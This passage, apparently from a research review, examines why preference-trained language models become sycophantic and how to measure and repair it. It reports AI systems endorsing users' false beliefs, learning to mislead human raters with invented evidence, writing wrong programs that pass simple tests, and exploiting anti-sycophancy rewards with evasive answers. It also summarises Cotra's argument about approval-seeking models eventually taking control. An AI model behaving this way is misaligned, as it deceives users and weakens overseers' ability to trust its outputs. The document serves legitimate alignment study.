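Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy that leaves the ratings as they are. They look for a model that endorses false beliefs no more often than the base model does and otherwise stays as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the model that ordinary training would produce. There is exactly one such model. Training reaches it by subtracting a constant λ from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief, where

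λ = β · ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

In the 55/45 example, λ is 0.20, the same as the reward gap, and agreement stays at 20% instead of rising to 65%. When training would reduce sycophancy anyway, λ is zero, so the penalty has no effect.

The penalty lowers the reward of every agreeing answer by the same amount, so it doesn't change how agreeing answers rank against each other, or how corrections do. For example, a clear correction still scores higher than a muddled one. This is why the penalty disturbs the rest of the training as little as possible.

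The penalty has to account for the extreme rewards. In the example with the absurd answers, the average gap is −0.02, so a penalty seems unnecessary, but at β = 0.1 the formula gives a λ of about 0.40.

Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not work on new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore describe a version with one λ for all prompts that contain a false belief. This version keeps average sycophancy at the base model's level but lets it rise on some prompts and fall on others.

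Even a perfect penalty only returns the model to the base model's rate of endorsing the belief. If that rate was 20%, the trained model will also endorse the belief 20% of the time. A larger λ would lower the rate further, but that goes beyond the minimal correction.

The penalty also requires a detector that recognizes both the false belief and the endorsement. Endorsement can be subtle, as when an answer mentions only the evidence on the user's side. If a detector misses a tenth of the agreeing answers in the 55/45 example, those answers keep their advantage of 0.20 and, at β = 0.1, grow from 2% of the output to 13%. Total agreement rises to 29%, and the detector now misses almost half of it.

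The whole analysis assumes unlimited votes, a reward model that can represent them, and training that reaches the exact optimum. With a finite reward model, over-optimization could change the result. Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with their penalty, so it is unknown whether the penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than the cruder penalties others have tested.

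### The argument from approval as the target

According to the covariance theorem, sycophancy rises only if the reward favours it. Some people make the stronger claim that a reward based on human approval will always favour it somewhere. In a 2021 guest post on the blog *Cold Takes*, Ajeya Cotra compares the developers of a powerful model to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can't tell a good business plan from one that only sounds good, so may well hire a "Sycophant", who does whatever makes the child happy in the short term.

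Cotra uses "sycophant" for any model that single-mindedly pursues approval, so endorsing a user's false belief is a special case of sycophancy. One of her examples is a financial adviser that puts its customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent.

She sets out the argument more fully in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), an essay about how far more capable systems trained on human feedback might eventually take control from people. The part that bears on sycophancy runs roughly as follows:

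1. Training makes the answers that raters approve of more likely, whether or not they are true.
2. Raters predictably prefer some false answers to true ones.
3. A capable model can recognize when they will do so.
4. Training favours a model that gives the false answer in those cases, because it earns more reward.
5. Better raters change which false answers win approval but never eliminate them.

Preference training works by rewarding responses that win approval, although Cotra expects developers to combine it with automatic rewards, and they now do.

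Raters almost certainly make predictable mistakes too. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training a model in the 1400s. If the model discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would earn more reward by hiding this. But her example is about the raters' beliefs, and those raters would also reward the model for contradicting a user who suggested that the Earth moves. Training on approval teaches a model to defer to its raters, and this leads to sycophancy towards users only if the raters are the users, share their mistakes, or like to see the model agree with users. The general argument therefore can't replace measurements of the reward gap.

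There is good evidence that training can teach models to give answers that win approval without being right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. After training, people approved of the answers more often, but the answers were hardly any more accurate. In one question-answering experiment, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The wrong answers had become more coherent and came with more convincing evidence, some of it invented.

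The study is about persuasion, since no user had stated a belief. The human judges had only 3 to 10 minutes per answer, and Wen and colleagues didn't test whether more skilled judges would have resisted better. When they trained models on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. So, by the feedback test, the persuasive errors came from a flawed reward and not from reward maximization alone.

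#### Whether training prefers honesty

People more optimistic than Cotra reply that honesty may be simpler for a model to learn. If raters reward true answers wherever they can check them, the model may learn to tell the truth in general, even where raters are wrong. Cotra thinks it is risky to rely on this, because training would have to be powerful enough to produce a very capable model yet weak enough to settle on behaviour that consistently earns less reward than an obvious alternative.

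Both sides could be right about different models. Suppose raters prefer correction on 70% of prompts and agreement on 30%, by the same margin. A model that can't tell these prompts apart has to treat them all the same way, and it gets more reward by correcting the user. A model that can tell them apart gets even more reward by correcting users on the 70% and agreeing with them on the 30%. If this is right, a more capable model would be sycophantic more selectively, and its sycophancy would be harder to detect. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2024), a position paper, similarly argues that future systems trained like today's could learn to deceive people for higher reward.

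A perfectly selective model agrees with false beliefs only where doing so earns more reward. If raters favour a false belief on 1% of prompts, an ideally trained model is sycophantic on about 1% of all prompts. Cotra compares this to the white lies that employees and politicians tell. She doesn't claim that it would be a disaster in itself, and worries mainly about how the underlying strategy would carry over to higher-stakes situations.

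#### Better-informed raters

Cotra argues that hiring more thoughtful raters only gives the model an incentive to manipulate them. That seems right as a claim about eliminating every error, but sycophancy can fall even if raters are imperfect. Once they lean slightly towards the truth, strong optimization favours it too. In the first table, a change of ten votes in a hundred accounts for the drop from 65% to 3% at β = 0.1.

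Better information can lead raters to reject sycophantic answers when they prefer them only out of ignorance. It does little when experts share the user's error, when no expert has an answer, or when a rater knows that an answer is flattering and likes it anyway.

#### Rules and other models as raters

Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports feedback from explicit rules or other models, which needn't inherit the biases of human raters. A rule that says to correct false statements politely does reward correction, as long as whoever applies it can recognize a false statement. But rules can also reintroduce the bias. In the experiment with Llama 3.2 3B described in the previous section, some of the rubrics rewarded agreement although nobody had asked for that. And a model used as a rater has usually gone through preference training itself, so it may have learned from earlier human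 raters to favor agreement.

According to Cotra, optimists also propose rewarding models for pointing out one another's faults. A rater who would have missed an invented quotation may be able to check it once a second model flags it. Raters can then judge more than they could alone, but they still have to decide which model is right. Pessimists reply that sufficiently capable models with goals of their own might cooperate instead of exposing each other.

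#### Verifiable rewards

An automatic check can remove approval from the reward altogether, as in the earlier example of the shopper and the jacket's price.

An automatic check still has to test what the developers care about, because one that is as easy to satisfy as a hurried rater has the same weakness. Wen and colleagues had no large set of human ratings for programs, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests. This imitated human raters, who mostly tried a few simple cases. No person rated anything during that training, but the model still learned to write wrong programs that passed the tests people later wrote for them.

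Most requests to an assistant also have no such check. A program can confirm a sum, but not whether a user's poem is good or whether he owes his sister an apology. Even where a check exists, it usually covers only the final answer. A model could give a shopper the right price and also praise his arithmetic, and the praise would not change a reward based only on correctness.

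## What each classification predicts about removing sycophancy

A developer can try to remove sycophancy by correcting the ratings, optimizing less strongly, or changing the objective. Each method should work for some causes and fail for others, so whether one works is evidence about the cause.

### Predictions for four causes

In the table below, "better-informed ratings" come from people who know the facts and compare the same answers again. "Stronger optimization" means a smaller β with the old ratings. "Changed objective" means training the model to match its raters. The last column covers how users rate an assistant that has stopped being sycophantic.

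| Cause | Better-informed ratings | Stronger optimization | Changed objective | Users' approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater error | Sycophancy falls | Little further rise | Little change | Recovers once users learn the facts |
| Considered user preference | Little change | Little further rise | Little change | Falls and stays lower |
| The objective | Little change | Sycophancy rises even with correct ratings | Sycophancy falls | Little change |
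| Joint cause | Sycophancy falls, possibly below the base model's level | Rises where raters lean towards agreement, falls where they lean towards correction | Shrinks to the size of the lean | Depends on why raters lean |

The rows for rater error and considered preference cover cases in which nearly all raters choose the agreeing answer. Suppose a base model agrees with a false belief half the time and 90% of raters prefer agreement. A model that matches its raters agrees 90% of the time, and one trained with β = 0.1 almost always agrees, so the objective makes little difference. If only 55% of raters prefer agreement, the model that matches its raters agrees 55% of the time and the one trained with β = 0.1 agrees 88% of the time.

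Real ratings look more like the 55% case, since raters in the datasets Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined favoured agreement only slightly. So where ratings do cause sycophancy, a joint cause is more plausible than either pure case. Rater error and considered preference are then competing explanations of why raters favour agreement.

If sycophancy reflects a considered preference, better information won't reduce it, but different raters might. A developer could hire raters and tell them to put accuracy first. Sycophancy would then fall, but the developer would have replaced the users' goal with another one rather than corrected a mistake.

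Like the feedback and objective tests, the table covers only what happens during preference training, and not sycophancy that a model had learned before.

### Whether the cause determines the cost of a repair

A feedback-caused effect can be hard to fix, even if the fix only requires correcting the ratings, and an objective-caused effect is not necessarily permanent, even if it returns whenever anyone maximizes a reward.

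Overconfidence can result from the objective even when every label is right, but RLCR nearly eliminated the error in stated confidence on some tasks without correcting any labels. Token confidence can be even easier to repair. Sahoo fitted a correction to Qwen3-8B's probabilities without retraining the model, which reduced calibration error by 40% to 64% and raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3.0 percentage points. Other effects of the objective are harder to repair, as MARA's mixed results on realistic tasks show, but none of these effects looks permanent.

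Typicality bias is a counterexample to the other inference. The bias is in the ratings, but there is no small set of bad pairs to delete, because almost every pair contains one answer that is more typical than the other. Subtracting the bias from the reward would require separating it from raters' preference for clear writing, which nobody has done well. Verbalized sampling works around the mode collapse that the bias causes but doesn't remove the bias.

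#### Sycophancy from neutral-looking data

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a similar problem with sycophancy itself. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that OLMo 3 7B answers correctly at first, then had a simulated user object in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model correct itself immediately. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, changed little.

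The DPO data consist of about 260,000 pairs of answers. For 125,000 of them, the developers had Qwen3-32B write the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B write the rejected one. They assumed the larger model's answer would usually be better, and nobody compared the two.

Hardly anything in the data looks sycophantic. The user corrects a fact in only 11 pairs, and the assistant doesn't abandon a right answer in any of them. Blank and colleagues had a language model check every pair for agreement with the user's stance, and it found agreement in 5.9% of the chosen answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen answer only 10.6% of the time. Someone who read the pairs would have expected training on them to reduce sycophancy.

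Their explanation is that the model learned how the two teachers differ. If one teacher writes all the chosen answers and the other writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

r(y) = ln(p_chosen(y)/p_rejected(y))

where the two probabilities are how likely each teacher is to write answer y. In the test with objecting users, Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Giving in would therefore have a reward of ln 22.5, or about 3.1, while standing firm would have a reward below zero. No pair needs to show a model giving in, as long as the trained model generalizes from the teachers' other differences.

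To test this, Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in how sycophantic the trained models became. The relationship is strong for such a simple measure, but larger and smaller teachers also differ in many other ways.

They then tried to filter the fault out with a method that scores each pair by how closely the difference between its two answers resembles the change that DPO made inside the model. The method's developers had used it to remove 63% of another unwanted behaviour by deleting 30,000 pairs. Deleting 60,000 pairs didn't reduce sycophancy. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs from the two Qwen teachers were enough to produce the full effect, so a developer could discard more than 70% of the dataset and still get it.

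The trained model gave in 35% of the time when Qwen3-32B's answers were labelled as the chosen ones and 0.6% of the time when the labels were swapped, compared with 12% before training. The prompts, answers and objective were the same in both runs. This is the clearest evidence so far that feedback determines the direction of the change, and it counts heavily against the objective as the sole cause.

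Swapping labels is not a practical fix, because it also teaches the model to prefer a weak model's answers in general. A better option is to take the chosen and rejected answers from a large and varied pool of models. The OLMo 3 developers had done this for another 125,000 pairs, and training on those alone produced less than half of the full rise in sycophancy. Tülu 3 8B, whose original pairs also came from such a pool, became slightly less sycophantic during DPO. When Blank and colleagues had the two Qwen teachers write new answers to the same prompts, sycophancy more than doubled.

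The fault was therefore in the feedback. Someone who knew where it came from could easily avoid it, but removing it was nearly impossible for someone who had only the finished dataset.

Their result also complicates the account based on the reward gap. The labels favoured correction in the pairs where agreement was visible, but the reward the model inferred from them favoured giving in to an objecting user. In the terms used earlier, this is a reward model error, although DPO has no separate reward model. Better raters wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

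### What a repair needs

To correct rater error, developers need a source of truth, such as an expert, a reference work or an automatic check. Sometimes the model can be that source. If it gives the right price of a jacket when nobody has suggested one, developers can train it to give the same price when a shopper suggests 60 euros. This removes the effect of the suggestion but preserves any mistakes the model makes without one.

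There is no correct amount of praise for a poem, but consistency can still be a target. A model that reviews the same poem more warmly when the user likes it is sycophantic, and we can tell this without knowing how good the poem is.

Penalizing sycophancy directly requires a detector that stays accurate under strong optimization. Shapira and colleagues think that reducing sycophancy is fairly simple with a reliable detector, and that the harder question is whether the other benefits of preference training survive.

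If users prefer sycophantic answers even after reflection, developers who remove sycophancy also have to accept lower user ratings, even with better detectors or feedback sources. If reward maximization and flawed feedback jointly cause sycophancy, developers can also optimize less, but this weakens everything else the model learns from the ratings.

### Two early remedies

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) changed only the training data. They worked with Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models that had been instruction-tuned, meaning fine-tuned with supervision on many tasks written as instructions. None of the stages they describe used raters' comparisons. Even so, the smallest Flan-PaLM repeated users' opinions 26.0% more often than the pretrained model it came from.

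Their remedy was to show the models that a claim's truth doesn't depend on who believes it:

1. Take labelled examples from 17 public datasets, such as a film review marked as positive.
2. Turn each into a true or false claim, for example that "this movie is great" is positive sentiment.
3. Add an invented user who agrees or disagrees with the claim, independently of whether it is true.
4. Remove the claims that the model gets wrong when no user gives an opinion.
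5. Fine-tune the model to give the right answer.

The fourth step matters because users seem right or wrong at random to a model that can't tell whether a claim is true, so the model may learn to guess. Wei and colleagues found that a model with 62 billion parameters was almost always right on the test of false sums described below when they included this step, but behaved erratically when they skipped it.

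After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, the models repeated users' opinions on politics, philosophy and language research 4.7% to 10.0% less often. A second test used false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, that a user claimed to believe. Before fine-tuning, all the models tended to agree with the user, although all but the smallest almost always rejected the sums when no user gave an opinion. After fine-tuning, the larger models were nearly always right, but the smallest got worse and agreed with every false sum.

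The opinion results may be narrower than they look. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, point out that sycophancy fell by an average of 20% on questions about language research, but the gains didn't carry over to politics and philosophy. A drop of 20% on one test and none on the other two would average about 7%, within the range Wei and colleagues report. In the example they print, the invented user is a professor with a doctorate in linguistics and the prompt asks about a claim in that field, so the training data closely resembled the test that improved.

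This changes only the data, not the training method, because the earlier instruction tuning was also supervised. It shows that changing the data can remove some sycophancy, but it can't show how ratings affect sycophancy, since ratings hadn't caused it here.

Papadatos and Freedman kept the answers and the selection method and changed the reward. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a reward model's internal activations, to recognize sycophantic answers. They then used the reward

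r_new = r − λ · s

where s is the probe's sycophancy score. They set λ so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the original reward did from one answer to another.

In their main test, Papadatos and Freedman had a language model review each of 300 poems three times, for a user who liked the poem, one who disliked it, and one who gave no opinion. They counted how often a review was more positive than the no-opinion review, and measured sycophancy as the percentage for users who liked the poem minus the percentage for users who disliked it. This gap is about zero for a model that ignores the user's opinion and 100 percentage points for a completely sycophantic one. For each request, they drew up to 32 reviews and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of reviews grew, the gap widened with the original reward and narrowed with the penalty.

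If the objective alone were the cause, stronger selection should have increased sycophancy under both rewards. The result fits a joint cause, because the reward determined whether sycophancy rose or fell. The penalty counts as a correction of the feedback, since the probe was trained on examples labelled for sycophancy. The test covered only praise, and nobody has shown that the probe would still work under reinforcement learning, which can search for sycophantic answers the probe misses far more thoroughly than choosing among 32 answers can.

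### Changing the objective

The best test of whether the objective contributes would be to change the objective while keeping the data the same. Blank and colleagues came close to this. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 on the chosen answers alone, without comparing them to the rejected ones, and sycophancy rose by less than half as much as it did with DPO.

A joint cause would predict this smaller rise, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the objective, because the new objective also used less of the feedback. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers ignores the rejected ones, and most of the information about the teachers was in the difference between the two.

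They also tried six alternatives to DPO that do use both answers, and all six made the model at least as sycophantic as DPO did. Switching to another way of learning from pairs evidently doesn't fix the problem. The objective test requires a method that trains the model to match its raters, and none of the six does that. Preference matching would, but Xiao and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy in their experiments.

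One of their findings doesn't fit what a joint cause would predict about stronger optimization. In runs on 25,000 pairs, models trained with a low β and a high learning rate were less sycophantic than models trained with OLMo 3's own settings. The learning rate differed as well as β, so this finding doesn't yet refute the prediction, but it is a reason to run a proper comparison.

Consistency training changes the model's objective without adding labels about what is true. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) proposes it as a largely self-supervised remedy and treats sycophancy as a case where the model changes its answer when only the wording of the prompt has changed. But *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that methods which reliably suppressed reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward) consistently made sycophancy worse.

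The two findings may be compatible, because a model can be consistent in different ways. If it has to give the same answer with and without the user's opinion, it must stop following that opinion. If it learns from whichever of its own answers are most stable, and it already agrees with users most of the time, it will learn to agree even more. In the 2026 experiments, the divergence between a small and a large model's answers was about ten times as high on the reward hacking prompts as on the sycophancy prompts. Sycophancy was the more stable behaviour, so a method that favours stability had more sycophancy to reinforce.

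#### A change of data and objective together

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, reduced sycophancy in five models, by up to 17 percentage points on a test in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They wrote 800 sets of prompts, each with one question and two texts that support opposite answers. In some prompts, a user who claims authority insists on one of the answers. The reward has up to five parts, which favour following the text and ignoring the authority. Most of the reward depends on comparing the model's answer with its own answer to the same text without user pressure, rather than with a known truth.

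Encouragingly, the remedy works on a kind of pressure that wasn't in the training data. But its success doesn't identify the cause, because Mohsin and colleagues changed the prompts and the reward, and also put the models through supervised fine-tuning first. Any of these three changes could account for much of the 17 points.

In their failed runs, which lacked safeguards, the model drifted towards short, noncommittal answers, which averaged under 60 tokens by step 400. An evasive answer doesn't give in to the user, so a reward against sycophancy can be exploited like any other reward.

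### Factual, opinion and social sycophancy in current open models

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage in SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. They chose these models because their developers have released the intermediate versions and most of the training data. They ran three tests:

- Factual: the model answers a question about mathematics or medicine, and a user argues against the answer with growing force, ending with a citation. The score is the share of right answers that the model abandons.
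- Opinion: a user describes their background and beliefs and asks which of two positions the model supports. The score is the share of answers that match the user's view, so 50% is neutral.
- Social: a user asks for advice or describes a conflict. The score averages how often the model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance and accepts the user's framing.

The table shows the averages for the three models.

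| Kind | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Social | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

The three kinds develop differently, so a single figure for a model's sycophancy would be misleading. After supervised fine-tuning, the models defended right answers better than the pretrained versions did, but they were much more inclined to share users' opinions and validate their feelings. Some of these changes came from mid-training, an earlier stage in which some developers continue training a model on a smaller, higher-quality selection of data. SmolLM3 abandoned only 24.5% of its right answers after mid-training, and supervised fine-tuning raised that to 53.4%. Most of its rise in opinion sycophancy came during mid-training. A high social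 score isn't always a fault, because people also comfort one another, sometimes appropriately.

Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause. It raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In every comparison, the model's score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% of its score after preference training.

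That 92% understates the importance of the later stages, because even a neutral model scores 50% on the opinion test. OLMo 3 scored 79.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 93.5% at the end. The earlier score is 85% of the later one, but only 68% if we count just the points above 50%.

Their other argument is that supervised fine-tuning used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training, and that the two sets of examples activated the models' internal representation of sycophancy about equally on average. But preference training depends on the difference between two answers, so the average is a poor measure of its effect. In all three models' preference data, the chosen answers activated that representation more than the rejected ones.

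Yang and colleagues also tested OLMo 3, and on their factual test DPO raised sycophancy only from 60.5% to 63.8%, whereas Blank and colleagues saw it rise from 12% to 32%. The arguments in Yang and colleagues' test are much more forceful, so the model may already have given in to most of them before DPO, leaving less room for an increase. The wording of a challenge matters a good deal, since every model Blank and colleagues tested gave in more often when the challenge named a specific wrong answer than when it merely objected.

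In both studies, Tülu 3 became less sycophantic on factual questions during DPO. Whether preference training raises or lowers sycophancy evidently depends on the data, as the joint hypothesis predicts.

Correcting the preference pairs would leave much of the opinion and social sycophancy in place unless the new pairs actively counteracted it. Raters may still have contributed indirectly, because other companies' models wrote a large part of the fine-tuning examples, and those models had been through preference training.

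The largest late increase came from a stage with verifiable rewards, which raised OLMo 3's opinion score by 11.7 points to 93.5%. This is the best candidate in these data for an effect that doesn't come from raters' preferences. But the same kind of stage added only 1.5 points for Tülu 3. Yang and colleagues also excluded answers that took no clear side, so the score could rise partly because the model had begun to take sides on different questions.

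Other open models vary widely in how often they abandon a right answer after a user suggests a wrong one. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026; not the group that proposed DCPO) tested this with questions from four datasets. On average, Llama 3.2 3B abandoned 74% of its right answers, Llama 3.1 8B 71%, Gemma 3 4B 50% and Qwen3 8B 17%. Gemma's rate ranged from 20% on arithmetic problems to 96% on checking factual claims.

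### Overcorrection

A model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score on most tests of factual sycophancy. Blank and colleagues' test, for example, includes only questions that the model gets right at first, so it can't distinguish sound judgment from stubbornness.

Ma and colleagues therefore measured yielding, which is abandoning a right answer when the user only insists on another one, and updating, which is correcting a wrong answer after reading a note with relevant evidence. An ideal assistant would update but not yield.

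They used DPO to train one version of each model on pairs in which the chosen answer keeps the same position under pressure. They trained a joint version on both these pairs and pairs in which the chosen answer accepts good evidence. The table shows the change for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points.

| Questions | Yielding, firmness only | Updating, firmness only | Yielding, both | Updating, both |
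|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Little-known facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Checking claims | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Arithmetic | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

When the model checked factual claims, training on firmness alone made it give in less often, but it also accepted evidence far less often. Adding pairs about evidence, with the same objective, removed that side effect and kept most of the benefit. Here too, changing only the data changed the direction of the result.

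Even with the better data, the joint version yielded more on arithmetic than the model had before training, and training on firmness made Qwen3 8B, which yielded least to begin with, yield more on all four sets of questions. Ma and colleagues also found the conflict when they used supervised fine-tuning and when they used steering, which shifts a model's internal activations while it answers. They suggest that the two behaviours share much of their machinery inside the model, since many of the same components were active in both.

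Developers can at least avoid rewarding disagreement for its own sake. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes a set of 1,000 preference pairs with equal numbers of prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer and the chosen reply disagrees, and prompts in which the user is right and the chosen reply agrees. The study also includes a control run with the same prompts and randomly shuffled labels, so any difference between the two runs comes from the labels rather than the extra training.

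### Users' approval

Only the predictions about approval could separate rater error from considered preference, and they are the least tested. The repairs described above were judged on sycophancy and accuracy, not on whether users liked the result. The limited evidence suggests that removing sycophancy would immediately lower approval. People in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues gave sycophantic answers higher ratings, and the users who tried the GPT-4o update before its release seemed to like it.

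Papadatos and Freedman raise a possibility that the table leaves out. People may prefer the agreeable answer in each comparison without wanting an assistant that always agrees. Someone might enjoy every compliment on her poems and still stop using the assistant once she notices that it praises everyone's poems. Ratings of single answers can't reveal this preference, even if every rater is well informed and sincere. To find out, a developer would have to let people use both an assistant that always agrees and one that doesn't for several weeks, then ask which they want to keep.

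How much user approval is lost by removing sycophancy probably also depends on the kind of sycophancy. The shopper who expects to pay 60 euros for the jacket finds out at the till that it costs 64, and is then likely to prefer the assistant that gave him the correct figure, whereas the poet may never find out what an honest reader would have said about the poem.
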